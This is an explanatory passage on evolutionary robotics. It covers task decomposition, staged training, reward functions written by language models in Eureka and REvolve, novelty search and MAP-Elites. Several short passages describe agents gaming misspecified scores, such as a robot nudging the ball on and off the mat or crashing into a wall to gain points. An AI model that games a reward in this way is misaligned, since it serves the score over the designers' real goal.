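Duarte and colleagues divided the task instead of making it easier. A small two-wheeled robot had to leave a room with obstacles, find a teammate in a maze and lead it back to the room. The maze had two successive junctions, giving four possible endings. Lights in the entrance corridor flashed on the left or right to show which way to turn at each junction, and the robot had to remember these signals.

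They first tried to evolve a single network for the maze. A robot that reached the teammate scored between 1 and 2, depending on its speed. One that hit a wall or entered the wrong branch got at most one third of a point, depending on how close it had come, and one that ran out of time got 0. Inaction therefore had the lowest score, and any failed attempt that made progress beat it. (The function also has a small flaw, since a robot that is about to run out of time does better by driving into a wall.)

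After ten runs of 1,000 generations each, the evolved networks solved the maze in 40 per cent of trials on average, and the best one in 83 per cent. A robot that always takes the same route would succeed in 25 per cent of trials, and one that uses only one of the two lights in 50 per cent. The score was graded and did not favour standing still, yet most runs failed to produce a robot that reliably used both lights.

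Duarte and colleagues then evolved separate networks for following a wall, turning left and turning right. Each took 100 generations per run, and the best of each kind succeeded every time. Another network, the arbitrator, learned which of the three should control the robot at any moment. With the same maze score as before and another ten runs of 1,000 generations, the arbitrators solved the maze in 93 per cent of trials on average, and the best solved it in 99.5 per cent. Training the three simple skills added little to the total computation, so the extra computation probably doesn't explain the improvement.

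They built the rest of the controller in the same way. One network learned to leave the room, a second arbitrator reused the three maze skills for the way back, and a main arbitrator chose between the three stages of the rescue. The complete controller had seven networks. In simulation, the ten versions of the main arbitrator completed the rescue in 85 per cent of trials on average, and the best version did so in 93 per cent. On a real robot, the best version succeeded in 22 of 24 trials. In these trials, the researchers remotely triggered the signal for finding the teammate.

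The main arbitrator was scored on its choice of network, regardless of whether the robot rescued anyone. For each stage, it got the fraction of time steps in which it had chosen the network meant for that stage, up to a total of 3. This score was easy to write and informative from the start, but it is slightly misspecified. Switching away from the maze network, even for one step, erases that network's memory of the lights. If the maze takes 500 steps, a single wrong choice after the lights lowers the score by only 0.002, yet the robot must then guess the route. This rarely happened in practice, as only about 3 per cent of trials failed in the maze.

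Duarte and colleagues never tested a single network on the whole rescue task, so their results measure the benefit of dividing the task only for the maze. They acknowledge that the method needs a task with fairly independent parts, and that it may prevent evolution from finding an elegant solution that nobody foresaw. But the parts can be reused in other tasks. Duarte, Oliveira and Christensen (2015) also applied the approach to a cleaning task, where they combined evolved behaviours with a hand-written one for opening doors.

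### When early lessons get in the way

A stage does harm if it selects for a habit that scores badly in the next stage. Suppose we start the fetching robot in an empty room and reward it for getting close to the ball. The fastest way to do that is to drive straight at the ball. Perhaps five of the hundred random policies tend to wander sideways. These score worse than the direct ones, so selection soon eliminates them.

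Now we add the wall with the gap at one end. Every policy drives straight at the ball and stops at the wall. The easy stage solved the problem of the flat start by leading the population into this local optimum. The wanderers might have found the gap, but they are gone, and evolution has to rediscover their behaviour through mutations that at first lower the score. A population that had started with the wall in place would at least have had five candidates.

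Working backwards avoids this trap. We could start the robot next to the mat with the ball already in its gripper, then with the ball on the floor in front of it, then on the near side of the gap, and finally at the far end of the room. Each stage adds something new before the part the robot already knows, so the robot still needs the old skill to finish. This requires a simulator or a person to repeatedly set up the situations that occur late in the task.

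Evolution can also overwrite an old skill while adding a new one, as Schmickl and colleagues suspected had happened on their uphill-and-downhill task. Duarte and colleagues' method protects old skills by fixing each network once it has evolved, but later stages then can't correct a flaw in it. A researcher who prefers a single network can keep testing it on the earlier tasks alongside the new one. In the Capture the Flag study, the staged populations returned to the first maze after finishing the last. The run that Nelson and colleagues plotted needed 250 generations for its first pass through the mazes but only about 50 for each of the next four, which suggests that the controllers had not forgotten much.

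The timing of the stages matters too. If we move on too early, no policy can cope with the harder task and the scores are flat again. If we wait too long, the population becomes more uniform and specialises in the easy version. A staged run can therefore end up worse than one that trained on the final task throughout. The only way to tell whether staging helps is to run both with the same total number of trials.

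### Searching for the reward itself

All these repairs need a person to see what goes wrong and rewrite the score. A program can do some of this work by running two searches, one inside the other. The outer search generates reward functions, and the inner search trains an agent with each one, by evolution or reinforcement learning. The outer search then measures how well each trained agent does on the original task, keeps the reward functions whose agents did best, and generates new ones based on them.

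In 2010, Niekum, Barto and Spector evolved reward functions using genetic programming, which evolves small programs instead of lists of numbers. They scored each function by how well an agent performed after learning from it. They found reward functions that helped agents learn better than the task's own reward did. They expected the approach to be most useful when environments vary or change, or when an agent has only a short time to learn.

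Genetic programming starts from random combinations of simple operations, so most of its first reward functions are nonsense, whereas a language model can start from a description of the task. Eureka, a 2023 system, gave GPT-4 the task description and the source code of the simulated environment, and prompted it to write a batch of reward functions in code. Eureka trained an agent with each function, picked the one whose agent did best, and gave GPT-4 a summary of how the value of each part of that reward had changed during training. GPT-4 then wrote an improved batch. The resulting rewards beat those written by human experts on 83 per cent of 29 simulated robot tasks.

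Both systems still use the original score. Suppose the fetching robot gets one point for a ball on the mat and zero otherwise, and a language model writes 16 reward functions. If each has a 5 per cent chance of producing an agent that fetches the ball even once, the chance that at least one does is 56 per cent. If none does, all 16 score zero, and the outer search faces the same bootstrap problem as an ordinary population. The outer search has an advantage only because a sensible reward function is much more likely to lead to success than a random policy is. That advantage comes from the task knowledge encoded in the language model, which now contains the assumptions the designer would otherwise have supplied.

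Each trial also takes a lot of computation because of the inner search. Testing 16 reward functions in each of five rounds takes 80 complete training runs. A reward function can win by luck, especially if each gets only one run, so the researcher should retrain with the winner several times before trusting it.

Eureka trained its agents with PPO, so its outer search selected rewards that worked for PPO. A reward that suits PPO can be a bad one for an ES, as the upright bonus was. A researcher who wants a reward for an ES should therefore use an ES in the inner loop, even if PPO would train faster.

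If the original score is misspecified, designing the reward function automatically makes the problem worse. For example, if the fetching robot's score rises every time the ball rolls onto the mat, the outer search will select the reward function that best trains the robot to nudge the ball on and off.

REvolve, presented in 2025, replaces the task score with human judgement. A language model again writes and revises the reward functions, but people compare the behaviour of the trained agents, and their preferences determine which functions survive. The tests covered driving, humanoid walking and manipulation with a robot hand, where good behaviour is hard to put into a formula. A person can recognise nudging at a glance, and can also prefer one failed attempt to another, which is impossible when every failure scores zero. But people can watch far fewer agents than a simulator can score, and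 they may favour behaviour that only looks competent.

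## Does it help to select for new behaviour instead of score?

An evolutionary algorithm can also select parents without using the task score. Novelty search selects policies that behave differently from earlier ones and uses the task only to test whether a policy has solved it. Selection then no longer rewards inaction, and the population can escape a dead end created by a misleading score. But novelty search works well only if the researcher's description of behaviour makes useful attempts count as new, and it is often slower than ordinary selection when there is no dead end to escape.

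### Measuring how new a behaviour is

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, describe the standard version. It leaves most of the evolutionary algorithm alone and replaces the fitness score:

1. The researcher chooses a few numbers that describe what an agent did in its episode. For the fetching robot, they could be the coordinates of the place where it stopped.
2. The program compares each policy's numbers with those of the current population and of an archive of earlier policies, and finds the k nearest.
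3. The policy's novelty is its average distance from these k neighbours.
4. The policies with the highest novelty become parents. Any policy whose novelty exceeds a threshold also enters the archive.

Written as a formula, the novelty of a behaviour x with neighbours μ₁ to μₖ is

ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

The archive keeps the search from cycling through the same behaviours. Without it, a population could leave one corner of the room and lose every policy that went there, and the same corner would later count as new.

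### Why standing still stops paying

Suppose we describe each mountain car by the highest point it reaches on the right-hand slope, from 0 at the bottom of the valley to 1 at the flag, and set k to 3. In the first generation most cars barely move. A car that stays at the bottom has at least three neighbours at 0, so its novelty is 0. A car that happens to rock back and forth up to 0.2 has a novelty of 0.2 and becomes a parent.

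Its children soon fill the region around 0.2. Once three other cars have reached that height, one more car there has a novelty of 0, while a car that reaches 0.35 has a novelty of 0.15. The novelty of each height falls as more cars reach it, so selection keeps favouring cars that climb higher. Novelty doesn't include the penalty for using force, so whether selection favours trying no longer depends on the condition p > C/R.

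Standing still can count as new if all the earlier cars moved, but only temporarily. With k = 3, a parked car has zero novelty once there are three others in the population or the archive.

Novelty search can also get past the bootstrap problem, since policies that all score zero may still behave differently. But the description of behaviour has to capture those differences. If we described the fetching robot's behaviour by the number of balls on the mat, every early policy would have the same description and a novelty of zero, so the algorithm would again choose parents at random.

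### The deceptive maze

Lehman and Stanley tested the method on a simulated robot that had to drive through a maze to a goal. The robot had six sensors for the distance to the nearest walls and four that indicated the direction of the goal. They used two mazes with dead ends close to the goal. In the harder one, the robot, like the fetching robot behind its wall, had to move well away from the goal before it could reach it.

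They compared three ways of choosing parents. The first based fitness on how close the robot finished to the goal, the second based it on how novel the robot's final position was, and the third picked parents at random. Everything else was the same, including the use of NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), which starts with small networks and gradually adds neurons and connections. Each run tested up to 250,000 policies.

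| Parents chosen by | Medium maze, runs solved | Average policies tested | Hard maze, runs solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 56,334 | 3 of 40 |
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 18,274 | 39 of 40 |
| Lottery | 21 of 40 | not given | 4 of 40 |

On the hard maze, selecting for closeness to the goal worked no better than choosing parents at random. The paper reports three successes for goal-based selection in one passage and four in a later one, but the conclusion holds either way. Novelty search needed about 35,000 policies on average in its successful runs.

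In *Emergence of Novelty in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2022), Herel, Zogatova and colleagues rebuilt the mazes with a different robot and a simpler algorithm that mutated networks of a fixed size. On the hard maze, selection by distance to the goal failed in all 50 runs, while novelty search succeeded in 23. Novelty search still did better, but its success rate fell from 98 per cent in the earlier experiment to 46 per cent. The two experiments differed in too many ways to tell which change caused the drop.

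Herel and colleagues also tried scattering small rewards over the maze and giving each one only to the first agent that reached it. This solved the hard maze in 35 of 50 runs. Like novelty search, the method makes a place less valuable once another agent has been there, but it needs no archive or distance calculation.

A maze suits novelty search unusually well, because an algorithm that keeps sending robots to new places in an enclosed space will probably reach the goal eventually. Lehman and Stanley therefore also evolved a two-legged robot that had to walk as far as it could in fifteen simulated seconds. They described its behaviour by its position at each second. Over 50 runs, robots from novelty search walked an average of 4.04 metres, compared with 2.88 metres for those selected for distance. The best robot from novelty search walked 13.7 metres, and the best one selected for distance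 walked 6.8 metres.

The gap is much smaller than in the maze, but the reason for it is similar. Early robots all fall over, and selection for distance favours those that fall furthest. More than 40 per cent of the runs that selected for distance ended with robots that took fewer than four steps. Under novelty search, any way of falling soon stops being new, so robots eventually have to take steps to end up somewhere different.

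### Choosing what counts as different

One objection is that novelty search still relies on the researcher's knowledge, which has only moved from the fitness function into the description of behaviour. In both of Lehman and Stanley's tasks, behaviour was described by the robot's position, and success also depended on position. In the walking task, a robot that ended up far from where the others fell had usually walked a long way. If the walkers had been described by their left knee angle instead, novelty search would have produced many different knee angles and perhaps no walking.

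The objection is right that the description matters, but it doesn't have to be very precise. Lehman and Stanley repeated the hard maze with several others:

- They recorded the robot's position 200 times during the episode instead of once at the end, which gave 400 numbers per robot. Performance did not drop significantly.
- They divided the maze into a grid and treated all positions in a square as identical. Grids finer than four by four made little difference. Even the four-by-four grid, which was the worst, needed only about three times as many policies as exact positions.
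- They described each robot only by its distance from the goal. Novelty search then solved the maze in 11 of 40 runs.

A coarse grid still treats distant places as different, but distance from the goal can be the same for both. A robot stuck in a dead end can be exactly as far from the goal as one on the correct path in another part of the maze. After many robots have entered the dead end, the one on the correct path no longer counts as new.

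Designing a behaviour description takes less knowledge than designing a shaping reward. The designer still has to know which differences in behaviour could matter, but not which of them count as progress. For the fetching robot behind the wall, it is easier to say that position matters than to say that moving away from the ball is good.

More general descriptions of behaviour exist, but they may reward differences that have nothing to do with the task. Herel and colleagues cite a method for Atari games that compares agents' action sequences by counting the edits needed to turn one into the other. It doesn't require the player's position on the screen, but it treats two agents as different if they press different buttons while stuck against the same wall.

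### When novelty is too easy to find

Novelty search can also use up all its evaluations on new behaviours that don't help solve the task. Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from the hard maze, so that robots could drive out into unlimited empty space. Novelty search then solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, not significantly better than the 2 of 100 for selection by closeness to the goal.

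This seems to conflict with the experiment that used 400 numbers, where the number of possible behaviours was also enormous. The results probably differ because of what a policy had to do to look new. Inside the closed maze, a robot that can't avoid walls soon gets stuck where others have been stuck before, so it must steer well to reach somewhere new. Outside the maze, a robot can reach a new place without any skill, just by taking a slightly different heading.

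Lehman and Stanley suggest setting a minimum condition that a policy must meet before its novelty counts. In the open maze, for example, the robot could be required to stay inside. This limits the search as the missing walls would, without changing the maze. But if the condition is too strict, no policy in the first generation meets it, and selection has no basis for preferring one policy over another.

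They give another possible reason for the success with 400 numbers. NEAT starts with small networks, so it tends to find simple behaviours before chaotic ones. An algorithm that starts with large networks might find the same space harder to search. They did not test this directly.

### Adding diversity to the score

A researcher who wants to keep the score can treat behavioural diversity as a second goal. Mouret and Doncieux did this in 2009 to overcome the bootstrap problem. Their algorithm kept the two measures separate by using a multi-objective method, in which one policy beats another only if it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one.

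Suppose robots A and B both score 0, but A has a diversity of 0 and B has a diversity of 3. B beats A, so selection can favour B even though neither has scored. Later, robot C scores 1 with a diversity of 1. Neither B nor C beats the other, because C has the higher score and B has the higher diversity. Both can remain, so the algorithm can keep unusual failures after it finds its first success.

Mouret and Doncieux evolved a controller for a light-seeking robot by selecting for diverse behaviour. Their results were qualitatively similar to those of an approach in which the designer defines intermediate goals. Selecting for diversity therefore offered a way to start evolution without such goals, but it required a description of behaviour.

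Combining novelty with the score also helps to refine solutions, because novelty search does not reward improving a solution once it has found one. Lehman and Stanley report that Mouret repeated their maze experiment with a multi-objective algorithm. Novelty alone found solutions fastest, but novelty combined with the score found more exact ones.

### Fixed habits that beat learning

Deception is especially hard to avoid when the aim is to evolve agents that learn during their lifetimes, because at first a fixed habit often scores better than a clumsy attempt at learning.

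Imagine an agent that makes 100 trips through a T-shaped maze and chooses the left or right end each time. One end pays 10 points and the other pays 1. The good end is on the left for the first 90 trips and on the right for the last 10. Compare three agents that all start by going left:

| Rule | Total points |
|---|---|
| Always go left | 910 |
| Change ends after a small payout, otherwise stay | 991 |
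| Change ends after a large payout, otherwise stay | 118 |

The learner in the second row beats the fixed habit by only 9 per cent. The agent in the third row scores very poorly, but it already has most of what a learner needs, since it remembers the last payout and lets it affect the next choice. A small mutation might be enough to reverse that response. Selection by score would almost certainly eliminate this agent before the mutation could happen, because nearly any network that goes left scores higher.

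If we instead describe agents by the sequence of ends they visit, "always left" and "always right" soon stop being new. An agent then has to switch ends to count as new. Agents that switch regardless of the rewards also count, so selecting for novelty doesn't specifically favour learning. It does preserve some of the unusual behaviours from which learning can develop.

*How Novelty Search Escapes The Deceptive Trap Of Learning To Learn* (Risi, Vanderbleek and colleagues, 2009) used a T-maze with adjustable deceptiveness and found that novelty search significantly outperformed selection by fitness. *Evolving Plastic Neural Networks With Novelty Search* (Risi, Hughes and Stanley, 2010) extended the work on networks whose connections change during the agent's lifetime. It found that novelty search discovered behaviours that could serve as stepping stones to learning, and that selection by fitness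 missed them.

### Evolution strategies that seek novelty

The experiments described so far used small networks and genetic algorithms. In 2018, Conti, Madhavan and colleagues, in *Improving Exploration in Evolution Strategies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, added novelty to the ES of Salimans and colleagues and applied it to deep networks. They tried three versions, which differ in the weight that each perturbation gets in the update:

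- NS-ES uses the novelty of the perturbed policy and ignores the reward.
- NSR-ES uses the average of reward and novelty, after converting both to ranks.
- NSRA-ES uses w × reward + (1 − w) × novelty, again with ranks. It starts with w = 1, lowers w when the score stops improving and raises it when the score improves again.

Each version kept five sets of parameters instead of one, all sharing an archive. It updated one set at a time, choosing more novel sets more often. NS-ES still uses reward to choose its final policy, returning the one that had the highest average reward during the run.

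The main test used a simulated humanoid rewarded for distance travelled in one direction. A trap with walls on three sides stood a short way ahead of its starting point. In all ten runs, the humanoid trained with ordinary ES walked into the trap and stayed there. Humanoids trained with NSR-ES got significantly further than those trained with ES or NS-ES, and those trained with NSRA-ES did best.

An example with two perturbations suggests why a variable weight helps. Suppose the humanoid is in the trap, and perturbation A pushes it harder against the back wall while perturbation B turns it back towards the opening. A ranks highest for reward (1) and lowest for novelty (0), and B's ranks are the reverse. If w, the weight on reward, is 1, only A counts. With equal weighting, both get 0.5 and cancel out. When w falls to 0.3, B gets 0.7 and A gets 0.3, so the update favours leaving. Once the humanoid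 is past the trap, the score improves and w rises again.

Using five parameter sets may explain part of the improvement. When some of them got stuck in the trap, their positions filled the archive, so the others received a higher novelty score for going around it. Conti and colleagues did not separate this effect from the effect of novelty itself.

On a version of the task with no trap, which rewarded walking in any direction, ES ended with higher rewards than NS-ES and NSR-ES, and NSRA-ES did about as well as ES. NS-ES still learned to walk consistently even though its updates did not use the reward, but its behaviour was again described by the robot's final position.

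Conti and colleagues also tested twelve Atari games. They described behaviour by the contents of the game's memory at every time step, which record such things as the positions of the player and the enemies. The networks themselves saw only the screen. These are the median scores over five runs for six of the games:

| Game | ES | NS-ES | NSR-ES | NSRA-ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frostbite | 367.4 | 250.0 | 2,978.6 | 3,785.4 |
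| Seaquest | 960.0 | 1,044.5 | 2,329.7 | 960.0 |
| Q*bert | 1,075.0 | 1,234.1 | 1,400.0 | 1,350.0 |
| Gravitar | 1,129.4 | 527.5 | 732.9 | 1,140.9 |
| Zaxxon | 9,885.0 | 1,761.9 | 6,723.3 | 7,303.3 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

These scores are now dated, but the comparison between the four methods is still useful. Across the twelve games, NS-ES beat the ordinary ES on two, NSR-ES on five and NSRA-ES on eight. The five games where NSR-ES did better were exactly those where Conti and colleagues had seen ES get stuck early.

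In Seaquest, where the player commands a submarine, the ES agent dived to the bottom, shot at fish and never came up for air. Surfacing means giving up points for a while, so the agent faced much the same problem as a mountain car that has to spend energy before it can succeed. NS-ES learned to surface in all five runs, but without a reward for shooting well it gained few extra points.

NSRA-ES got stuck just as ES did, because it lowered w too slowly. It could change w by 0.05 every 50 generations, so in a run of 200 generations w could not fall below 0.8. When Conti and colleagues allowed a change every 10 generations, its score was no longer significantly different from that of NSR-ES. An adaptive weight therefore still needs tuning, because the researcher has to decide how long the search should be stuck before w is lowered.

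None of the versions scored on Montezuma's Revenge, even after about two billion frames. An agent can make the record of the game's memory different in countless ways, and very few of them involve getting the key.

### Keeping the best policy of each kind

Quality-diversity methods search for a large collection of policies that behave differently, each of which scores well compared with others that behave similarly. The best known is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune introduced in 2015. It divides the space of behaviours into cells and keeps one policy in each. It adds a new policy if that policy's cell is empty, and replaces the existing policy if the new one scores higher.

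For the fetching robot, we could divide the room into a ten-by-ten grid and assign each robot to the cell where it stops. A robot that never moves competes only with others that stop in the starting cell. It may stay in the archive forever, but it fills only one of the hundred cells. If the algorithm picks parents at random from the filled cells, it picks that robot one time in a hundred when the archive is full. A robot that wanders towards the gap in the wall also survives, because it doesn't have to outscore robots that stop closer to the ball.

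The number of cells grows quickly as the description gets longer. With ten divisions per number, two numbers give 100 cells and six give a million. Herel and colleagues point to a variant, CVT-MAP-Elites, that limits the number of regions in such spaces. Feiden and Garcke (2023) developed a version that needs neither a grid nor a description with few numbers and fixed limits, and that occasionally wipes out part of the collection. It solved a maze better than classic MAP-Elites, an ES and a reinforcement learning method.

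By 2025, such archives had spread from robots to programs written by language models. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented that year, stores its programs in a database partly inspired by MAP-Elites. It found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's 1969 method needs when applied twice. That result alone doesn't show how much the archive contributed. Like the Darwin Gödel Machine, AlphaEvolve still relies heavily on scores to choose parents and uses its archive to keep alternatives available.

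### Evolution without a score

Some researchers remove both the score and the episodes, so that agents are selected by whether they survive and reproduce. Hamon, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier (2023), in *Eco-evolutionary dynamics of non-episodic neuroevolution in large multi-agent environments*, simulated thousands of agents on a grid of about 100,000 cells where food grows fastest near other food. Neither the grid nor the population ever resets. An agent loses energy at every step and gains some by eating. If its energy stays above a threshold for long enough, it produces a child in the same cell, with slightly mutated parameters. It dies if its energy stays below the threshold for too long or if it gets too old.

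Nobody ranks the agents, but those that feed themselves for longer leave more children. An agent that does nothing normally starves, but the settings determine whether it starves before it can reproduce. Suppose a newborn has E units of energy above the threshold and loses e units per step. Without eating, it stays above the threshold for E/e steps, so idle agents can breed if reproduction takes fewer steps than that. With E = 10 and e = 0.5, a newborn has 20 steps. If reproduction takes 15, an agent that never moves can have a child, and so can that child, unless reproducing uses energy. The designer no longer writes a fitness function but can make much the same mistake when setting the energy rules.

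In one run that Hamon and colleagues analysed, two strategies coexisted. Some agents travelled in nearly straight lines and ate whatever they came across. Others hardly moved and could look idle, but they secured more food by staying near patches of it and eating only now and then, which let the patches spread. When the researchers tested 50 agents from the population, each alone in a small world, nine ate more greedily when food was scarce than when it was plentiful.

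In a second run, the population stripped the map of food patches, and nearly all the agents were travellers. Three of the five runs collapsed after several generations, even though Hamon and colleagues had tuned the settings to find a stable world. A population that overeats can destroy the conditions it depends on, which can't happen when the world is reset every episode.

This approach is better suited to studying how behaviour evolves in a shared environment than to training an agent for a chosen job. To get the fetching robot to bring back the ball, we would have to make the ball a source of energy, then decide how much energy it provides and whether the robot gets any for just touching it.
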